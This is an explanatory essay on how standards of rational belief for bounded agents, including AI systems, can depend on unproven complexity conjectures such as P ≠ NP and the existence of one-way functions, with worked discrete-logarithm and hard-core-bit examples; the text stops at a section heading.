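# Resting standards for AI beliefs on unproven complexity conjectures

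## Why would a theory of belief need an assumption about hard problems?

A standard of belief is a rule about which credences an agent ought to have, or which ones count as good enough, where a credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The best-known standard, Bayesianism, requires an agent to keep its credences in line with the probability axioms and revise them as evidence comes in. Nobody can fully comply with it, because it does not allow for ignorance of mathematics. Several people looking for a replacement have turned to cryptography, which has precise ways of describing what someone with limited computing power cannot find out. They want to excuse a bounded agent (an agent with limited computing time) for not knowing what no fast procedure could have worked out. But mathematicians have proved very little about what fast procedures cannot do, so cryptographers work from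 conjectures, and several famous conjectures about hard problems turned out to be false in October 2026. A theory of rational belief can therefore depend on an open problem in computer science.

### Why a coherent agent knows every theorem

Yuan (2016) observes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that most people who consider whether the $10^{100}$th digit of pi is a 7 will settle on a credence of about 10%. The digit is not random, but nobody has the computing power to work it out.

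A credence of 10% breaks the rules all the same. Yuan writes the rules for a coherent assignment $P$ of probabilities to mathematical statements as three axioms:

- $P(\top) = 1$, where $\top$ is a trivially true statement;
- $P(\varphi) = P(\psi)$ whenever $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are equivalent;
- $P(\varphi) = P(\varphi \wedge \psi) + P(\varphi \wedge \neg\psi)$.

If the digit is a 7, the axioms of arithmetic prove it through a very long calculation. For an agent that is certain of those axioms, every provable statement is equivalent to $\top$, so the second rule requires a credence of 1. If the digit is not a 7, then "it is not a 7" is a theorem and gets credence 1. Substituting $\top$ for $\varphi$ in the third rule shows that the credences of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, so the credence that the digit is a 7 must be 0. The coherent credence is therefore 0 or 1, not 10%.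 This reasoning assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience.

The probability axioms work well enough for uncertainty about a coin that someone has tossed out of sight. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) contrasts this with uncertainty about what a known program will print, such as one that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. Someone can work out what the program prints just by thinking, but not how the coin landed. Probability theory doesn't describe how beliefs should change as someone thinks for longer, because it assumes that agents have already worked out everything that follows from what they know.

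In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring reject three attempts by philosophers to weaken the axioms just enough. Daniel Garber restricted the axioms to a small language containing only the sentences relevant to the problem, and let the agent be unsure whether one sentence entails another. But the language also contains everything that can be built from those sentences with "and", "or" and "not", including tautologies far too complicated for a person to recognize. Ian Hacking held agents only to the logical connections they know about, which excuses even the most obvious blunder if the agent doesn't know the connection. Jaakko Hintikka let agents spread their belief over "impossible worlds", which look possible but break the laws of logic. If those worlds must obey some weaker logic, the agent is omniscient about that logic, and if they need not obey any, its beliefs can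 be completely chaotic. Skipper and Bjerring find that these approaches lack an account of what an agent can and cannot infer with the resources it has.

### "Ought implies can", and why "do your best" is not enough

One could keep logical omniscience as an ideal and accept that everybody falls short of it. The usual reason for not stopping there is the principle that "ought implies can". If a ten-ton truck has pinned someone to the ground, a bystander has no duty to lift it, because she can't. The same seems to go for beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* uses an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak: to check 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency, a person would have to go through some $1.4 \times 10^{42}$ cases, which would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia describes the cases as pairs of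 beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The large number is $2^{140}$, the number of ways to mark each of the 140 as true or false.)

Richard Feldman and Earl Conee opposed the principle in 1985, arguing that some standards of belief lie beyond normal human limits. In a case that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy builds on their argument, a mother cannot bring herself to assess the evidence that her son committed a crime, but her evidence still justifies believing that he is guilty. That seems right, but her obstacle is distress, not a lack of computing power. It seems much less plausible that a person who knows the axioms of arithmetic ought therefore to know the $10^{100}$th digit of pi.

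Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* describes a debate over which limits excuse an agent. Jennifer Carr holds that only convention makes a small memory an excuse and a tendency to misread statistics a fault. David Thorstad replies that the limits that count are those of an agent's fixed cognitive architecture, and accepts that what is rational then varies from one agent to another. Lopez-Wild also objects to the ideal theory that, if everyone is irrational by its standards, a careful planner is no better than someone who consults horoscopes. This objection is a bit quick, since a defender of the ideal can say that the planner comes closer to it. These arguments don't prove that standards must be attainable, but they do give a good reason to want an attainable one, if only to separate excusable ignorance from carelessness.

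"Do your best" is attainable by definition, but it gives almost no guidance. Cherniak's minimal condition was that an agent should sometimes eliminate some of its inconsistencies, which an agent could meet by doing so only rarely. Herbert Simon's advice to settle for an option that is "good enough" has the same problem, since someone has to set the threshold. For mathematical beliefs, "do your best" does not specify which methods were open to the agent or how long it should have spent on them. If a person gives 50% probability to some distant digit of pi being 7, there is no answer to whether they made a mistake without a list of the methods they could have used.

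Lopez-Wild proposes a sharper limit, based on what a computer could do with unlimited time and memory. If even that computer could not satisfy a norm, the norm does not apply to real agents. This limit is precise and the same for everybody, but it is far too generous about what agents can work out about pi. A short program will eventually print the $10^{100}$th digit, so computability alone does not excuse anyone for not knowing it. The limit also has to account for how long the computation takes.

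Definitions in cryptography suggest a standard on which a credence is good enough if no *efficient* procedure could do better. This standard is precise and does not depend on how hard a particular agent tried. It also covers every possible efficient procedure, including those nobody has invented yet, so applying it to a real question can require a proof that no fast method exists.

### Easy and hard problems

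An efficient algorithm is one whose running time stays below some polynomial in the length of the input. Schoolbook multiplication is efficient because doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work, but guessing a password by trying every string of $n$ bits is not, since each extra bit doubles the work. Efficient algorithms may also make random choices. Goldwasser follows this convention in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, but notes that the definitions of security would still make sense if the line were drawn elsewhere, for example between linear and quadratic time. The convention is coarse because it concerns only how running time grows as inputs get longer, so an algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps counts as efficient although nobody could run it on a long input.

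For finding a digit of pi, the input is the digit's position. The position $10^{100}$ takes only 101 digits to write down, so an efficient method would find that digit in a number of steps polynomial in the input's length. Known methods for finding the $n$th digit need at least roughly $n$ steps, with $n = 10^{100}$ here.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. NP contains those where a "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. A Sudoku puzzle can be painstaking to solve, but checking a finished grid takes seconds (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone with access to the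 data can quickly check a proposed list, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying all the groups. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for all. The conjecture that P differs from NP, written P ≠ NP, implies that no such algorithm exists.

The question was still open when Fortnow published that post on December 3, 2026. Most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, and some give a probability. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported lowering his from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger conjecture about how slow one such problem must be. He then reported raising it to 96% when AI systems proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. If the axioms of mathematics settle the question, none of these three numbers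 is coherent. Yet all three seem reasonable, and a usable standard should allow them.

P ≠ NP would not by itself excuse much ignorance, because it is a claim about the worst case. It means that, for certain problems, every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, but those inputs could be so rare that they never come up. To excuse an agent's ignorance about the questions it actually faces, a theory needs to assume that problems are hard on average. Factoring shows how much worst-case and average difficulty can differ. The product of two whole numbers chosen at random is even three times out of four, so 2 is an easy factor to find. But when the two numbers are large primes of about the same length, no efficient method of recovering them is publicly known.

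A one-way function is the cryptographer's way of being precise about average-case hardness. It is a function $f$ that is easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm inverts on more than a negligible share of inputs. Spelled out, for every efficient algorithm $A$ and every constant $c > 0$, once the input length $k$ is large enough,

$$\Pr[A \text{ finds some } z \text{ with } f(z) = f(x)] \le \frac{1}{k^c},$$

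where $x$ is a random string of $k$ bits and $A$ sees $f(x)$ and the length $k$. Multiplication of large primes is the standard candidate. Another uses a prime $p$ and a suitable base $g$, and sends $x$ to the remainder of $g^x$ after division by $p$. With $p = 11$ and $g = 2$, the input 7 gives 128, which leaves remainder 7. Going backwards is easy here with a table of ten entries, but there is no publicly known efficient way to do it when $p$ has many hundreds of digits.

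Even if this second function is one-way, its output still reveals some information about $x$. Goldwasser notes that the last binary digit of $x$ is easy to compute from the output, so an agent that sees the output and stays at 50% on whether $x$ is odd has missed something it could have known. The facts for which 50% is the right credence are called hard-core bits, and finding them takes a separate argument.

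These functions are only candidates. benwr (2026) writes in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that there are basically no problems that anyone has proved to be both easy to pose and hard to solve. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which systems are affected, except that the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards agency, are not.

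The last piece of vocabulary concerns telling things apart. Imagine a generator, a fixed procedure that stretches a random seed of 100 bits into a string of 200 bits. It can produce at most $2^{100}$ different strings out of $2^{200}$, a vanishing fraction. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed and so recognize the generator's output almost without error. An efficient observer might have no such luck. A distinguisher is an algorithm that tries to tell samples of one distribution from samples of another, and its advantage is how much more often it answers "yes" on the one than on the other. Two distributions $X$ and $Y$ are computationally indistinguishable if for every efficient distinguisher $A$ and every $c > 0$, once the strings are long enough,

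$$|\Pr[A(X) = 1] - \Pr[A(Y) = 1]| < \frac{1}{k^c},$$

where $k$ is now the length of the strings. Output that is indistinguishable in this sense from fair coin tosses is pseudorandom. A generator that printed 0101… would fail at once, because checking whether the bits alternate is a fast and nearly perfect test. Goldwasser reports a theorem that ties this idea to the previous one: one-way functions exist if and only if there are two distributions, both easy to generate, that differ substantially and that no efficient algorithm can tell apart.

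The definition applies only to distributions, so it can't be applied to pi, which has a single sequence of digits and no random seed. The natural assumption for pi is that no efficient procedure guesses far-off digits correctly more than about one time in ten.

### How the conjectures are related

If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP. Suppose instead that P = NP, and that you have an output $y$ of an easily computed function $f$. Whether some input beginning with 0 gives $y$ is an NP question, because such an input would itself be a short proof of "yes". An efficient algorithm can therefore answer it, which gives you the first bit of an input that produces $y$. You can find each remaining bit the same way, keeping the earlier bits fixed. This inverts $f$ with as many questions as the input has bits, so $f$ is not one-way.

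If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody knows whether the converse holds. Hard problems could exist without any practical way to produce hard instances together with their solutions, which a one-way function would provide. Goldwasser says that perhaps the most interesting problem in cryptography is to prove or disprove that one-way functions exist exactly when NP differs from BPP, the counterpart of P for algorithms that use randomness. As of December 2026, neither the existence of one-way functions nor P ≠ NP has been proved, and a proof of P ≠ NP could still leave the existence of one-way functions open.

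In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow explained that researchers assume certain problems are hard and derive other results from those assumptions because they have no tools for proving strong lower bounds on the time that problems take. The post listed a strong form of ETH among the bolder assumptions and judged that it was unlikely to be disproved in the near future. Ten years later, Fortnow described the disproof of both this strong form and ETH itself in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

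### Three ways for a standard to depend on a conjecture

It matters a great deal how a standard of belief depends on the conjecture. The conjecture may be needed to state the standard, to make it attainable by the agent, or to derive its verdict on a particular question.

A theory of belief may need the assumption because its rules refer to hard problems. One such rule is "give credence 1/2 to any yes-or-no fact that a one-way function hides". If one-way functions don't exist, the rule covers no questions, and an agent that relies on it has no guidance. Even if they do exist, an agent has to assume that a particular function is one-way to apply the rule to it.

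*To be attainable.* Consider a rule that mentions no hard problem: be certain of every statement that has a formal proof of at most $n$ symbols, and of no other statement. An agent whose time is polynomial in $n$ and in the length of the statement can follow this rule if and only if P = NP. If P = NP, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), one could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Conversely, an agent that followed the rule could answer every question in NP, because the statements involved have short proofs whenever they are true. For example, a list of names proves "This network contains 300 people who all know each other." For anyone who accepts that ought implies can, P versus NP therefore decides whether the rule binds bounded agents. A proof that P = NP would remove their excuse for not following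 it in theory, though the algorithm might still be too slow to use.

A theory of belief may need an assumption about hard problems to determine how confident to be in a particular claim. Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices and require that no efficient trading strategy with a limited risk of loss can make unlimited profits against them. Stating this criterion requires no conjecture, and they prove that a computable algorithm satisfies it. The algorithm eventually gives about 10% to "the $n$th digit of pi is a 7", but only if late digits of pi are hard to predict. If someone found a fast way to predict them, the criterion and the proof would still hold, but the 10% figure would be wrong.

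A single conjecture can serve more than one of these purposes. On the standard suggested earlier, a credence is good enough if no efficient procedure could do better. An agent might face a series of yes-or-no questions whose answers are "yes" half the time. If no efficient procedure can predict the answers, 50% is the right credence and the agent meets the standard without effort. If such a procedure exists, 50% is wrong, and the agent has to find a method that may have escaped mathematicians for decades.

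## How does a hardness assumption tell an agent what to believe?

Someone picks a whole number $x$ from 1 to 22, raises 5 to the power $x$, divides the result by 23 and tells an agent only the remainder $y$. Suppose $y = 8$. The agent knows the rule, so everything about $x$ follows from what it knows. Recovering $x$ from $y$ is called the discrete logarithm problem, and with numbers this small it takes a minute. As $x$ goes from 1 to 22, the remainders are 5, 2, 10, 4, 20, 8, 17, 16, 11, 9, 22, 18, 21, 13, 19, 3, 15, 6, 7, 12, 14 and 1. Only the sixth is 8, so $x = 6$.

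If we replace 23 with a 600-digit prime $p$ and 5 with a suitable base $g$, nobody can write out the list. What the agent should believe about $x$ then depends on what someone asks about it.

### Two facts about the same number

The agent can quickly find out whether $x$ is even by raising $y$ to the power $(p-1)/2$, which is 11 in the small case. Since $5^{11}$ equals $-1$ modulo 23, $y^{11}$ equals $(-1)^x$, which is 1 when $x$ is even and $-1$ when $x$ is odd. Repeated squaring keeps the work short. Modulo 23, $8^2$ is 18, $8^4$ is 2 and $8^8$ is 4, so $8^{11} = 8^8 \cdot 8^2 \cdot 8$ has the same remainder as $4 \cdot 18 \cdot 8 = 576$, which is 1, and $x$ is even. A 600-digit prime takes about 2,000 squarings, which a laptop does in well under a second, so an agent with a laptop should be certain whether $x$ is even.

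A second question is whether $x$ lies in the lower half of its range, from 1 to $(p-1)/2$. For $y = 8$ it does, since 6 is less than 11. The answer is just as fixed as the answer about evenness, but no comparable shortcut to it is known. Blum and Micali (1984) showed in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits* that any efficient way of predicting the half would give an efficient way of computing discrete logarithms. If discrete logarithms are hard, the half is a hard-core bit, a yes-or-no fact about the input that no efficient algorithm can predict from the output noticeably better than by guessing.

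Lecture notes from the University of Washington sketch how the conversion works. With a device that always identifies the correct half, you can find $x$ from $y = 8$ one binary digit at a time. The test for evenness shows that the last digit of $x$ is 0. Because the exponent is even, 8 has two square roots modulo 23, namely 10 and 13 (100 and 169 both leave remainder 8). Their exponents are 3 and 14, one in each half. Square roots modulo a prime are easy to find, and you use the device to identify 10 as the one with the exponent in the lower half. The exponent of 10 is odd, so the next digit of $x$ is 1. Dividing 10 by 5 makes the exponent even again and leaves 2, whose square roots are 5 and 18. The device identifies 5 as the root to use. Since 5 is the base itself, its exponent is 1, which gives the remaining digit. The digits from last to first are 0, 1 and 1, so $x$ is 110 in binary,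 or 6. With a 600-digit prime this takes about 2,000 rounds.

A real predictor might be right only 51% of the time, so Blum and Micali run it on many randomized versions of the same problem. Multiplying $y$ by $g^r$ for a known random $r$ shifts the hidden exponent by $r$, which makes each run a fresh instance and lets the errors average out. A shift can push an exponent across the boundary between the halves, and the full proof has to keep such cases rare. According to Stanford's *Hardcore Bits*, a predictor that runs in time $t$ and beats guessing by $\epsilon$ on an $n$-bit prime yields a discrete-logarithm algorithm that runs in time about $tn^3/\epsilon$.

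### From guesses to credences

Blum and Micali's theorem is about algorithms that guess, and a credence of 0.7 is not a guess. To connect the two, let $b$ be 1 if $x$ lies in the lower half and 0 if it does not, let $q$ be the agent's credence that $b = 1$, and charge the agent the squared error $(q-b)^2$. Lower scores are better. Under this rule an agent that is 70% sure expects its best score from reporting exactly 0.7, so it has no reason to exaggerate. Since $b$ is always at distance 1/2 from 1/2, multiplying out gives

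$$(q-b)^2 = \tfrac14 + \left(q-\tfrac12\right)^2 - 2\left(q-\tfrac12\right)\left(b-\tfrac12\right).$$

Take the average over randomly chosen $x$. The middle term is what the agent pays for moving away from 1/2, and the last term is what it earns for moving in the right direction. The hardness assumption limits these earnings. To see how, turn the agent into a guesser that answers "lower half" with probability $q$ and "upper half" otherwise. The guesser is right with probability

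$$\mathbb{E}\left[qb + (1-q)(1-b)\right] = \tfrac12 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(q-\tfrac12\right)\left(b-\tfrac12\right)\right].$$

If the agent is efficient, so is the guesser. If no efficient predictor beats guessing by more than $\epsilon$, the agent's average earnings are at most $\epsilon$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}(q-b)^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac14 + \mathbb{E}\left(q-\tfrac12\right)^2 - \epsilon.$$

An agent that always says 0.9 or 0.1 is always 0.4 away from 1/2, so it scores at least $0.25 + 0.16 - \epsilon = 0.41 - \epsilon$. As long as it is efficient, it does worse than an agent that always says 1/2, which scores 0.25, however it chooses between 0.9 and 0.1. On whether $x$ is even, the same scoring rule favors a confident answer, because always saying 1/2 still scores 0.25 while an agent that runs the test and reports the result scores 0.

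The inequality also limits how far a good agent can be from 1/2. If it scores no worse than 0.25, its average squared distance from 1/2 is at most $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, it can be more than 0.1 away from 1/2 on at most one question in 10,000. It should move away from 1/2 when the answer is easy to find. For example, an agent that sees $y = 25$ with base 5 and a 600-digit prime should be certain that $x = 2$. Such easy cases are so rare among random values of $x$ that they hardly affect the average.

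The argument also works if squared error is replaced by a penalty of $\log_2(1/c)$ bits, where $c$ is the agent's credence in the true answer. Always saying 1/2 then gives a penalty of 1 bit per question, while saying 0.9 or 0.1 and being right half the time gives an average penalty of about 1.74 bits. *Unifying computational entropies via Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Agrawal, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a counterpart for the whole of $x$. For any one-way function with $n$-bit inputs, an efficient agent that spreads its credence over the possible inputs has an average penalty that exceeds an omniscient agent's by more than any fixed multiple of $\log n$, once $n$ is large.

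### From discrete logarithms to any one-way function

The lower-half question was chosen for one function, and other functions hide different things. Vadhan and Rosen (2006) point out in *Hardcore Bits* that a one-way function can reveal a large part of its input. For instance, you can turn any one-way function into another that prints the first half of its input unchanged and scrambles only the second half. The new function is still one-way, but an agent should be certain of every digit in the first half.

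In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a question that works for every one-way function $f$. The agent sees $f(x)$ and a random string $r$ as long as $x$, and must say whether $x$ has an odd number of 1s in the places where $r$ has a 1. If $x$ is 1011 and $r$ is 0110, then $r$ selects the second and third digits of $x$, which are 0 and 1, so the answer is yes. A predictor that was always right would reveal $x$, because a string $r$ with a single 1 selects a single digit. Goldreich and Levin proved that a predictor that beats guessing by even a small but noticeable margin can be used to invert $f$ on a noticeable share of inputs. If $f$ is one-way, the scoring argument therefore applies as before, and the agent's credence should be 1/2.

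Blum and Micali also combine hard-core bits into a sequence. They start from a secret seed, apply the function repeatedly, record one hard-core bit at each stage, and output the bits in reverse order. With the prime 23, a seed of 6 leads to 8, then 16, then 3. The numbers 6, 8, 16 and 3 lie in the lower, lower, upper and lower half, so the output is lower, upper, lower, lower. If some method could predict the last entry from the first three, someone who had only the 8 could compute 16 and 3, write down the halves of 3, 16 and 8, and use the method to learn which half the hidden 6 is in. Predicting the sequence is therefore at least as hard as predicting the hard-core bit.

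A sequence passes the next-bit test if no efficient method correctly predicts any bit from the earlier ones noticeably more than half the time. Blum and Micali report a theorem by Andrew Yao that such a sequence passes every other efficient statistical test. The proof replaces the bits with coin tosses one position at a time. If a test behaves differently on the original sequence and on pure coin tosses, its behavior must change noticeably at some position, and that change can be used to predict the bit there.

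Yao's theorem gives the agent far more than a credence about the next bit. It can treat the whole sequence as coin tosses for any question that an efficient test could settle. For example, it can be about 96% confident that a block of 100 bits contains between 40 and 60 ones, although the seed has already decided the matter. (Some theories of forecasting go further and make such tests the judge of whether a forecast is right.)

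Nikolopoulos (2026) notes in *Quantum One-Way Functions and Related Cryptographic Primitives* that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. The justification for treating fixed bits as coin tosses therefore depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist. P = NP would rule out one-way functions, and so generators too. Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* describes how a predictor could then read bits until only one continuation was possible and predict that one.

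### MacFie's fair bets

*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie 2017) fits arguments of this kind into a general theory of belief about mathematics. A "plausibility function" assigns each statement in some class a number from 0 to 1, representing the odds at which the agent would accept a bet on it. MacFie limits computing time, for example to a polynomial in the length of the statement, and assumes a probability distribution over the statements the agent will meet. The rational plausibility function is the one with the best expected score among those the agent can compute within the limit.

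The scores have to be averages. If they measured worst-case error, an agent could do no better than always answering 1/2 on any problem that no efficient algorithm solves completely, even if a fast method is right 99% of the time. Always answering 1/2 gives a squared error of 0.25 on every input. No efficient function can have a lower worst-case error, because rounding its answers would then solve the problem.

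The discrete-logarithm argument becomes a calculation inside this model. The statements have the form "the logarithm of $y$ lies in the lower half", the distribution comes from choosing $x$ at random, and the function that always answers 1/2 is within $\epsilon$ of the best. MacFie never mentions one-way functions, and the model can be stated without them, but working out which function is best requires a hardness assumption. MacFie grants that people may be unable to identify the best feasible function, but still defines it as the rational one. The model also lets plausibilities depend on the agent's resources, so a faster computer or a new algorithm can change them much as new evidence changes ordinary probabilities.

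A bounded agent with a credence of 1/2 is right not to offer even odds to everyone who asks. In MacFie's average-case model, the agent bets "against nature", not against someone who chooses the questions. An opponent who chose them could pick $x$, compute $y$, and then bet at even odds on an answer they already know. MacFie also considers a market for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A seller sets prices with an efficient algorithm, and an equally limited trader chooses what to buy. MacFie cites a result by Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma that, unless P = NP, an efficient trader can gain more than some fixed amount infinitely often. So P ≠ NP, which the argument for 1/2 assumes, also implies that an opponent can exploit every efficient list of prices for satisfiability.

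### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure how much of a source of data looks random to an observer with limited time. They consider all programs that run within a time limit $T$ and assign a probability to each possible $n$-bit string. For data $X$ they pick the program

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\},$$

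where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits. The expected penalty of $P^*$ is the time-bounded entropy of the data, the part that stays unpredictable. The length of $P^*$ is what they call epiplexity, the amount of structure that the observer can learn.

The output of a generator that stretches a random $k$-bit seed into $n$ bits has only $k$ bits of classical entropy, because only the seed is random. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the output's entropy is between $n - 2 - n\varepsilon(k)$ and $n + c$, where $\varepsilon(k)$ is the largest advantage of any efficient distinguisher and $c$ is a constant. Its epiplexity is at most $c + n\varepsilon(k)$. So the observer can hardly do better than to treat all $2^n$ strings as equally likely.

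The proof uses good credences to build a distinguisher. Because the probabilities add up to 1, at most one string in 1,024 can receive at least 1,024 times the probability it would have under a uniform distribution. If the generator's outputs reached that level noticeably more often than random strings, checking the assigned probability would efficiently tell them apart. The same argument works for other multiples, and adding up the cases gives the lower limit.

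Suppose an agent begins with equal credence in every $x$ and can compute $y = f(x)$, so it is certain of $y$ once it knows $x$. If $f$ never sends two inputs to the same output, Bayes' theorem requires the agent to become certain of $x$ when it learns $y$. Finzi and colleagues show that if $f$ is a one-way permutation (a one-way function that only rearranges the strings of each length), an efficient agent that predicts $y$ well from $x$ must violate Bayes' theorem. The probability it gives to $x$ and $y$ together depends on which it considers first, and for some $x$ the two results differ by a factor that grows faster than any polynomial in $n$.

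The half-range question is a small example of the same thing. The agent starts at 1/2, can check that $5^6$ leaves a remainder of 8, and stays at 1/2 on learning that $y = 8$. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bounded agent is an ordinary Bayesian who merely lacks some information. The agent's credences are incoherent, and if the hardness assumption holds, it could make them coherent only by making worse predictions in the forward direction.

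The theorems need a somewhat stronger assumption than usual. Those about generators require security against "non-uniform" attackers, which are given some advice for each input length, even if no efficient procedure could find it. The definition of $P^*$ requires this because it selects the best program separately for each $n$, and that program may contain useful facts that nobody knows how to compute. A theorem that epiplexity can grow without limit assumes one-way functions secure against such attackers, and guarantees growth only in proportion to $\log n$. The violation of Bayes' theorem requires one-way permutations with the same security.

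Finzi and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict cellular automata, rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict it 48 steps later. They quickly mastered rule 15, kept improving on rule 54 and made no progress on rule 30. In a separate test with eight steps of rule 30, a network learned to predict the later row from the earlier one as well as possible, but never did so in the reverse direction. These results match what the theorems imply for bounded agents. But one kind of learner failing at a task is weak evidence that every efficient algorithm would fail, and rule 30 is only conjectured to be one-way.

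### One question on its own

These results concern averages over random questions, but an agent with a particular 600-digit $y$ wants a credence about that $y$. If one fast program always prints "lower half" and another always prints "upper half", one of them is right about that $y$. The claim that no efficient algorithm does better than 1/2 is therefore false for any single question. MacFie accepts this and concludes that a problem with only one input makes no sense, since the best output is the truth. Placing the question in a larger class doesn't fully solve this, because a plausibility function can still have the answer to that one question built in.

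Counting a program's length against it, as Finzi and colleagues do, deals with stored answers when there are many questions. A table of 1,000 answers adds about 1,000 bits to the program and removes 1,000 bits of penalty, so storing it brings no advantage. A genuine method has a fixed length and keeps reducing the penalty as more questions are added. With a single question, a program can reduce the penalty by only one bit, and the choice of programming language can easily change its length by more than that.

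To apply the average to a single case, an agent would naturally treat this $y$ as a random draw. A good policy for questions in this class is then to assign a credence of 1/2. But one question belongs to many classes. If the person who chose $x$ likes short exponents because they save time, $x$ is almost certainly in the lower half, and an agent that knows this should say so. MacFie lists the choice of a class for a question as one reason two people could reasonably disagree about a plausibility. A hardness assumption doesn't remove this disagreement, because its distribution is fixed in advance.

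### Does Rogaway's reply carry over?

Cryptographers have the same trouble with hash functions, which turn a file of almost any length into a short fingerprint (512 bits for SHA-512). Users of SHA-512 count on nobody finding a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. There are more files than fingerprints, so collisions must exist, and for each one there is a very short program that prints it. As the blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* explains, people who call SHA-512 collision-resistant mean that no human knows such a program, as far as anyone can tell.

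The usual remedy is to define security for a large family of hash functions and pick one at random after the attacker has settled on a program. A stored collision for one member is then useless against most of the others. This again replaces a single question with an average. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, objects that this remedy misdescribes practice. The US standards agency published a single function, SHA-1, an older hash function, and never said that it had drawn it at random from a family. The challenge was to find a collision in that function.

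Rogaway proposes that the theorems give an explicit recipe for converting any attack on the protocol into a collision. The traditional form, "if an effective attack on the protocol exists, then an effective way to find collisions exists", is useless for a fixed hash function because the second half is always true.

Digital signatures are one example. To sign a long message, people usually sign its hash. An attacker may request signatures on messages of its choice and then has to forge one on a new message. The reduction runs the attacker and records every message and its hash. If the forged message has the same hash as an earlier one, the two messages are a collision. Otherwise, the attacker has broken the underlying signature scheme. So as long as nobody knows how to find a collision or break the underlying scheme, nobody knows how to forge signatures. Rogaway emphasizes that such a guarantee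 is useful now, "independent of mathematical truth". If people need another 100 years to learn how to factor huge numbers, a signature scheme with an explicit reduction from factoring is safe until then.

Much of this also applies to beliefs. The square-root procedure for discrete logarithms is also explicit, so an agent whose credences about random half-range questions reliably beat 1/2 could use its own method to compute logarithms. An agent that doesn't know how to compute logarithms therefore has good reason not to expect credences of 0.9 to be more accurate than 1/2. This advice doesn't depend on a proof that discrete logarithms are hard, and it would still be sound if an undiscovered fast algorithm existed.

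Rogaway's approach can find fault with a method for assigning credences, but not with a single credence. Anyone can check a hash collision by hashing the two files and comparing the results, and with a good hash function luck will practically never produce one. By contrast, a correct answer to a yes-or-no question proves nothing, because a coin toss is right half the time. If an agent assigns credence 0.9 to a claim about one $y$ and the claim is true, no procedure can compute a logarithm from that one answer. The approach fits better when the question is "what is $x$?", because a lucky guess is practically impossible and anyone can check the answer by raising $g$ to that power.

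Resting the standard on human ignorance also has a drawback. Unlike "no efficient procedure could do better", the standard "nobody knows a better procedure" depends on what people have discovered, and it leaves open whose knowledge counts. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 "have always existed", and their statement leaves open whether discrete logarithms are affected. If they found a fast way to compute discrete logarithms, then 1/2 was never the right credence about the lower half by the first standard, but by the second it may still be right for everyone outside the two companies and the government.

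### An agent with a quantum computer

Even with all the mathematics settled, the right credence depends on the agent's computer. Nikolopoulos notes that Peter Shor's algorithm computes discrete logarithms in polynomial time on a quantum computer. An agent with a large enough quantum computer should therefore be certain whether $x$ lies in the lower half, just as an agent with a laptop should be certain whether $x$ is even. Finding questions on which the quantum agent should stay at 1/2 requires functions that are hard to invert even on a quantum computer. Current candidates include problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Hard-core bits and pseudorandom generators work for such functions too, although the proofs sometimes need extra care.

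Blum and Micali used a coin toss to illustrate the dependence on resources. Someone who bets on the coin while it spins in the air will win half the time, although its motion has already fixed the outcome. A pocket calculator won't help, because the coin lands before the bettor can enter anything. But a computer powerful enough to photograph the coin and work out its speed might let the bettor win 51% of the time.

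## Can a forecast count as right because no efficient test refutes it?

If discrete logarithms are hard, an efficient agent can hardly improve its average score by moving away from 1/2 on whether the hidden exponent $x$ in $y = g^x$ lies in the lower half of its range. We can also defend the credence of 1/2 without appealing to scores. Suppose a critic sees many values of $y$, each labeled "lower" or "upper", and the labels are either all true or all chosen by coin tosses. If no efficient critic can tell which, then nothing such a critic can observe counts against the agent's 1/2.

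In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) turned this kind of defense into a standard for forecasts in general. They considered algorithms that give a patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years, or a borrower a 90% chance of repaying a loan. Each patient lives or dies only once, and with enough data no two patients are alike, so nobody can check the 70% by counting survivors among identical cases. An observer can still check whether outcomes simulated from the forecasts look like the actual outcomes.

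### Real outcomes and simulated ones

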